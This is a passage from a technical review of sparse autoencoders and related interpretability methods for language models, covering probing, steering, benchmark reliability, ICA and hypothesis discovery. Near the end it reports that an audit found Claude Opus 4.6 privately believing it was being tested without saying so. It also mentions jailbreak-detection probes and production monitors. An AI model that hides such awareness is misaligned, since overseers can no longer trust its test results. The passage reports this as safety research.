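Later layers mix in the surrounding words, but random mixing does not erase the differences between tokens. This helps explain why descriptions of factors in an untrained network can score highly. The score only tests whether a description predicts when a factor is active, so these descriptions can be true. They would be misleading only if someone took them as evidence of what the network had learned to do.

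A factor that is active on one word is weak evidence of what a network learned in training, because it could exist without any training. A factor that responds to the same idea in many different words, or to a word in only one of its senses, would be harder to get from a random network. An average explanation score does not distinguish between these cases, because an easy description of a single word counts as much as a correct description of an abstract idea.

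### What the strongest examples hide

People usually interpret a factor by starting with the inputs that activate it most, which can make the factor seem easier to interpret than it is. The word intrusion test relies only on these inputs. If SPINE's values are close to 0 or 1 and a factor's average is 0.15, the factor is active for about 2,250 of the 15,000 words in the training vocabulary, but the judges see only four of them.

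Labeling a factor from its strongest examples can mislead when the factor has two meanings. Suppose a factor activates with strength 2 on legal terms, which occur in 1% of texts, and with strength 1 on medical terms, which occur in a different 4%. Its 15 strongest examples are all legal, so a reader would call it a legal factor, even though four fifths of the texts that activate it are medical.

Korznikov and colleagues' procedure would partly catch this mistake. The description comes from the strongest examples, but the procedure tests it on texts that activate the factor at various strengths. If those strengths occur in the same proportions as in ordinary text, 40 of the 50 active texts are medical. A judge who relied on the description "legal terms" would classify only the other 10 and the 50 inactive texts correctly, for a score of 0.60.

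A factor's meaning can seem less clear when people also look at its weaker examples. In a separate check on the image model CLIP, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs whose weights were random. For rarely active factors, they displayed images from the top of the activation range and the 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles. Some trained factors in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in the other two layers were still ambiguous.

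The inactive texts cause a different problem because they are random, and few of them come close to the factor's meaning. For a factor that represents contract clauses, the description "legal text" is far too broad, but it would still separate the factor's active texts from random web pages almost perfectly. Absorption would also mostly go unnoticed, because a random sample of 50 inactive texts might contain few or none of a factor's exceptions, such as "short" for the "starts with S" factor.

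A score based on equal numbers of active and inactive texts also doesn't show how often a description would be wrong in ordinary use. Suppose a judge using the description accepts 85% of the active texts and 5% of the inactive ones. The score is 0.90, the same as the average for the trained SAE. If the factor is active in 1% of ordinary texts, then among 10,000 texts the judge correctly accepts 85 and wrongly accepts 495. About six out of seven texts the judge accepts would not activate the factor.

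## Whether sparse features help with practical tasks

A factor that is easy to interpret may still not help with practical tasks. Researchers have therefore compared SAEs with other methods for detecting, removing and adding concepts. For detection, the main alternative to sparse probing is a dense probe, a classifier that uses the whole activation instead of a few SAE factors. To remove a concept, researchers set its factors to zero and check that other concepts remain intact. To add a concept, which is called steering, they change the activation from $x$ to $x+\alpha w_k$, where $w_k$ is the concept's atom and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The obvious alternative to steering is to ask for the concept in the prompt.

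### Detecting a known concept

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each text, they took the last token's activation from a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B. Their sparse probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 SAE factors whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" texts. They compared these with probes trained on the raw activations, using logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text.

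Testing many SAE probes and reporting only the best would give them an unfair advantage over a single baseline. If ten SAE probes and one baseline were equally good, and each measured AUC had an independent random error of about 0.01, the best of the ten would appear to beat the baseline by about 0.015 on average. Kantamneni and colleagues instead measured what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation AUC, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on separate test data. Validation scores are misleading when labels are wrong or the test data differ in kind from the validation data, so in those conditions they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

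| Condition | What varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, slightly lower AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% "yes" | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted test data | Another language, altered names and similar changes, on 8 tasks | Often worse |

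Greater sparsity didn't help either. Among the public SAEs for Gemma, those with the largest number of active factors gave the best probes, and probes that used more factors did better than probes that used fewer.

The readable labels helped a little. On three of the tasks with shifted data, a language model ranked the top eight factors by relevance so that Kantamneni and colleagues could drop the irrelevant ones. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a text, the model ranked a factor for mentions of living rooms first and one for objects in scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top factor raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on one about logical entailment. The researchers concluded that the third task needed all eight. They later wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for SAEs had repeatedly disappeared once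 they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar experience in 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to train probes that detect prompts with a harmful purpose. The 4,046 training prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. The 3,850 prompts in the main test came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. Some of these test prompts only looked harmful, such as requests to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

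The dense linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on the new kinds of prompt. A probe on a single SAE factor could not even fit the training set. A probe on about 20 factors fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions did significantly worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE failed to reconstruct some of the information about harmful intent.

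An encoder computes the code from the activation, so the code cannot add information about a concept. A sparse probe can therefore outperform one trained on the activation only by generalising better, because with fewer inputs it has fewer accidental patterns to rely on. Both groups had expected this advantage but did not find it.

Researchers disagree about how much this counts against SAEs. In a comment on the DeepMind post, Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that sparse probes might not generalise better than dense ones even with a perfect decomposition into readable factors. On this view, the experiments test whether classifiers benefit from depending on only a few concepts, not whether the SAE found the right ones. Another commenter suggested that the network's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the benchmark's definition. An SAE that found the network's concept,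 which is the one an interpretability researcher wants, would then do worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. The commenter proposed checking whether factors predict the network's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied to Marks that he would have accepted a small gap, but that a large one means the SAE did not find the right concepts for a task that matters.

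Marks prefers tests in which a person uses the meanings of the factors. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies but has learned to rely on gender. Someone who can interpret the factors can switch off the ones about gender, without needing labelled data that separate gender from profession. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so the example is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first seemed.

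### Steering a model's output

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and others published in 2025, covers both detection and steering. According to *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), it has 500 concepts, with artificial texts that do or do not contain each one. Four methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did, including logistic regression on the activations of Gemma-2-2B and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

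In the steering test, a model answers a question such as "where should I visit today?" while the experimenter tries to make the answer include a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model judges whether the answer is fluent, relates to the question and includes the concept. All three criteria are necessary because a very large $\alpha$ could make the model write about the bridge and ignore the question. For the SAE, the experimenters increased the factor that best predicted the concept. Prompting and finetuning on answers that contain the concept both worked better than steering with the SAE.

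Peng and colleagues point out that prompting is hard to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. The choice of factor may also have put the SAE at a disadvantage. The random baselines suggested that knowing when a factor is active can be a poor guide to what its atom does, so the best factor for detecting a concept may be a poor one for steering. Peng and colleagues cite later work by Arad and others, who concluded that SAEs are good for steering with the right features. But in the later steering test that included mixtures of factor analysers, prompting still beat every unsupervised method.

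### Removing a concept, and the reliability of the scores

SAEBench tests removal with targeted probe perturbation, which uses texts in several classes, such as news articles on different subjects. The experimenter trains a probe for each class and finds the $N$ factors most strongly associated with one of them, say world news. Setting these factors to zero and rebuilding the activation should damage the probe for world news and leave the others intact. The score for class $c$ is therefore

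$$\text{damage to probe }c\;-\;\text{average damage to the other probes}.$$

If the accuracy of the world news probe falls by 0.25 and the accuracy of the other probes falls by 0.03 on average, the score is 0.22. Destroying the whole activation would reduce the accuracy of all the probes about equally, so the score would be close to zero.

David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found serious faults in this test. He ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that can be distinguished from noise at the 95% level.

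| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 5 factors, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing with 5 factors, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, $N=500$ | 0.345 | 0.039 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, $N=50$ | 0.094 | 0.083 |

At $N=50$, the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the average score for a single run of each to tell them apart. At $N=500$ the noise is smaller, but scores fell as the SAEs trained, so an early version would score higher than the finished one. Chanin found similar faults in a related test, which measures how well an SAE can remove a misleading cue from a biased probe, and advises against using either test to evaluate SAEs. The most reliable test was sparse probing on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, although variants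 of the same SAE design were hard to tell apart even with this test.

### ICA as a compact alternative

Supervised probes have the advantage of labels, so a closer comparison is with other methods that find directions without labels, such as ICA. Standard ICA software often fails on the activations of modern language models, and Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that researchers have underestimated the method partly for this reason. They adapted ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

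For each layer, they took a million activations and scaled each to length 1, which stops a few enormous activations from dominating. They then subtracted the mean $\mu$ and applied a matrix $K$ that makes the remaining directions uncorrelated with variance 1. The FastICA algorithm then finds the ICA rotation $Q$. The component scores are

$$s=QK(\tilde x-\mu),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the rescaled activation. The pseudoinverse of $QK$ maps scores back to activations, so its columns serve as atoms. For comparison, each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google, needed between 4 and 16 billion training tokens.

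FastICA normally accepts a solution only when every component has converged, so a few oscillating components can make a whole layer fail. Liu and Han also accept a layer if 95% of its components have converged, and they mark the others as unstable. If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again. With the full number of components, the standard procedure succeeded on 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Rescaling the activations raised this to 8, and the 95% rule raised it to 10.

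The resulting components were much further from Gaussian than random directions. The atoms of public SAEs lay in between, although SAE training does not aim for this. Rare activity explains part of the connection. A signal that is on for a fraction $p$ of tokens and off for the rest has excess kurtosis

$$\kappa=\frac1{p(1-p)}-6,$$

which grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. A GPT-2 component for the word "after" had $\kappa=298$, the value for an on-off signal that is on for about one token in 300. ICA can therefore exploit the sparsity of features without a sparsity penalty.

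To check whether the components had meanings, Liu and Han drew 50 stable ones at random from each model. Expert annotators studied examples, proposed a label for each component, and wrote prompts that should activate it and similar prompts that should not. For instance, a component labeled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon in a video game, and 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about when to leave before dinner. Using similar prompts tests a label more strictly than using random texts, as the usual explanation score does.

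The annotators could label 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert wrote new prompts for these 127 and judged 121 of the labels supported and 6 partly supported. But the second expert already knew the first label, and the annotators labelled only one end of each component, the one with the strongest example. Liu and Han did not test SAE factors the same way, so the result does not show that ICA components are more readable than SAE factors.

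The meaning of 54 of the components was tied mainly to particular words, which is weak evidence about what the network has learned. Others depended on more context, such as a Gemma component for referring back to one of two alternatives just introduced in the text. Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens each component required before it responded. The least Gaussian components tended to require the fewest, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Searching for non-Gaussian directions may therefore favour local patterns, which are also the easiest to label.

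The SAEBench comparison used eight probing datasets and two layers of each model. Liu and Han split each component into a positive and a negative half to match the non-negative factors of an SAE. Besides the public SAEs and PCA, they tested ITDA, which builds an activation dictionary with little training. On one layer of Gemma, they also tested Matryoshka SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

| Method | Sparse probing | Targeted probe perturbation |
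|---|---|---|
| Public SAEs | Similar to ICA | Worse than ICA at small and medium $N$, similar or better at large $N$ |
| Small Matryoshka SAEs | Worse than ICA | Not compared |
| ITDA | Worse than ICA | Not compared |
| PCA | Worse than ICA | Not compared |

Chanin's audit makes the last column weak evidence, and Liu and Han themselves caution against reading it in isolation. Sparse probing is a less noisy test, and ICA beat PCA on it. The two are equally compact, so ICA's advantage came from choosing better axes. Finding a few directions that identify a familiar topic does not seem to require an overcomplete dictionary or a sparse reconstruction.

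One possible reason is that SAE factors are narrower. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, Liu and Han found ICA components that stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check" and "cash", while most SAE factors peaked at one token or a short span. SAEBench averages each factor's activation over a whole text before fitting the probe, which should favour a component that stays active throughout a topic. If an SAE splits the topic into many narrow factors, a probe limited to a few factors will miss the rest.

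This also helps explain why SAEs catch up at large $N$. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so ICA can provide at most 4,608 half-components. Removing 500 of them removes at least 11% of the basis and is likely to damage other concepts. In an SAE with 16,384 factors, 500 factors are only 3% of the total.

ICA's good scores don't make it a replacement for SAEs. The benchmark's labels, such as the subject of a news article, are broad, and a few components may cover them well while leaving out thousands of rarer features. Most ICA components also had only a moderately similar atom in the public SAEs, so each method finds some directions the other misses. Liu and Han recommend starting with ICA, which takes little compute, before deciding where a larger dictionary is worth the extra compute.

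### Finding concepts that nobody has specified

Probing and steering both start from a concept that the researcher has already chosen. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when the goal is to discover an unknown concept. For example, a newspaper editor might want to know what makes readers click on a headline. The editor would have to think of surprise as a possible reason before training a probe for it, but an SAE supplies a list of candidate concepts to search.

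Their main example is a method that Movva, who co-wrote the position paper, developed with others. It trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects the factors that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model describe each factor to produce a hypothesis. In tests on data such as headlines and congressional speeches, the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than selecting coordinates of the embeddings directly, prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting short phrases. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

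The method can work with flawed factors because the researcher can check each hypothesis without the SAE. If a factor suggests that surprise attracts clicks, the researcher can label headlines for surprise and test whether the surprising ones get more clicks. A factor with many exceptions, as in feature absorption, can still lead the researcher to the right hypothesis, but the same exceptions would cause errors whenever the factor was used as a detector.

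Peng and colleagues describe further cases in which SAEs suggested something that researchers had not specified:

- In data that developers use to train models on human preferences, SAE factors showed that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.
- A comparison of two versions of the language model OLMo 2 found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts.
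- SAEs trained on protein models identified features that predict properties such as stability at high temperatures, which gives biologists hypotheses about how structure affects function.
- Using a close relative of SAEs, Lindsey and others found a factor for "rabbit" active in a language model before it began the line of verse that would end in that word. Further interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

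These successes support different claims. The headline study shows that SAE factors are useful categories for describing texts, whether or not the embedding model itself uses them. The rhyme study makes a claim about a network's computation, so it needed the interventions.

The division between known and unknown concepts also does not explain all the results. Finding an unexpected flaw in a dataset is a form of discovery, and SAEs helped Smith and colleagues notice that formatting, such as a closing bracket, gave away which dataset a prompt came from. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with simple methods, without an SAE. Marks likewise reports that semantic search was a good baseline in an exercise where teams looked for a model's hidden flaw. Discovery with SAEs therefore needs strong baselines as much as detection does. Among these cases, Peng and colleagues describe such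 a comparison only for hypothesis generation.

### Controlling false discoveries

Searching thousands of factors will turn up some that appear to predict the outcome by chance. If a researcher tests 10,000 factors unrelated to the outcome, about 500 will be significant at the 5% level. A language model can write a plausible description for many of these, which makes the false positives harder to recognise. The simplest protection is to choose hypotheses on one part of the data and test them on another, correcting for the number tested.

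Statisticians have also developed the knockoff method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected factors. The researcher generates an artificial copy, called a knockoff, of every factor. Swapping any factor with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the factors and copies unchanged. The researcher generates the copies without using the outcome, so a copy has no connection to the outcome beyond what the real factors explain.

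A model then predicts the outcome from the real factors and their copies together. Let $d_k$ be the importance of factor $k$ minus that of its copy. If the factor adds nothing to the prediction once the other factors are known, $d_k$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many large positive ones are accidents. The researcher selects the factors with $d_k\ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

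$$\frac{1+\#\{k:d_k\le-t\}}{\#\{k:d_k\ge t\}}\le q.$$

If 100 factors exceed their copies by at least $t$ and 7 fall short of theirs by at least $t$, the estimated share of false discoveries is $(1+7)/100=8\%$, which meets a target of $q=10\%$.

This guarantee requires realistic copies, which are hard to make for SAE codes. Most entries of a code are exactly zero, whereas entries drawn from a Gaussian model almost never are. The prediction model could then treat real factors differently from their copies for reasons unrelated to the outcome. When two atoms are near-duplicates, neither factor adds much once the other is known, so the method may select neither. A valid selection shows only that a factor helps predict the outcome, so the researcher still has to check the factor's description separately.

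### How laboratories use these tools now

After its negative results, Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour, but no longer expected them to transform the field. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team described a broader move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly.

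Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on decomposing networks into interpretable components and explaining how these work together. It now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal fewer problems. Another is that models have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to achieve, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such translation tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a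 primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second predicts the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, as in an SAE, but the intermediate code is text instead of a sparse vector. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods because the training objective does not directly reward faithful descriptions.

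Another of Anthropic's tools, the Jacobian lens, uses a linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a preliminary version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

The interpretability company Goodfire is returning to the network's own neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that one can predict when they will be active. Public collections of SAEs are still appearing, however. Qwen-Scope, one of the collections Liu and Han compared with ICA, dates from 2026, and its creators present sparse features as tools for developing language models.
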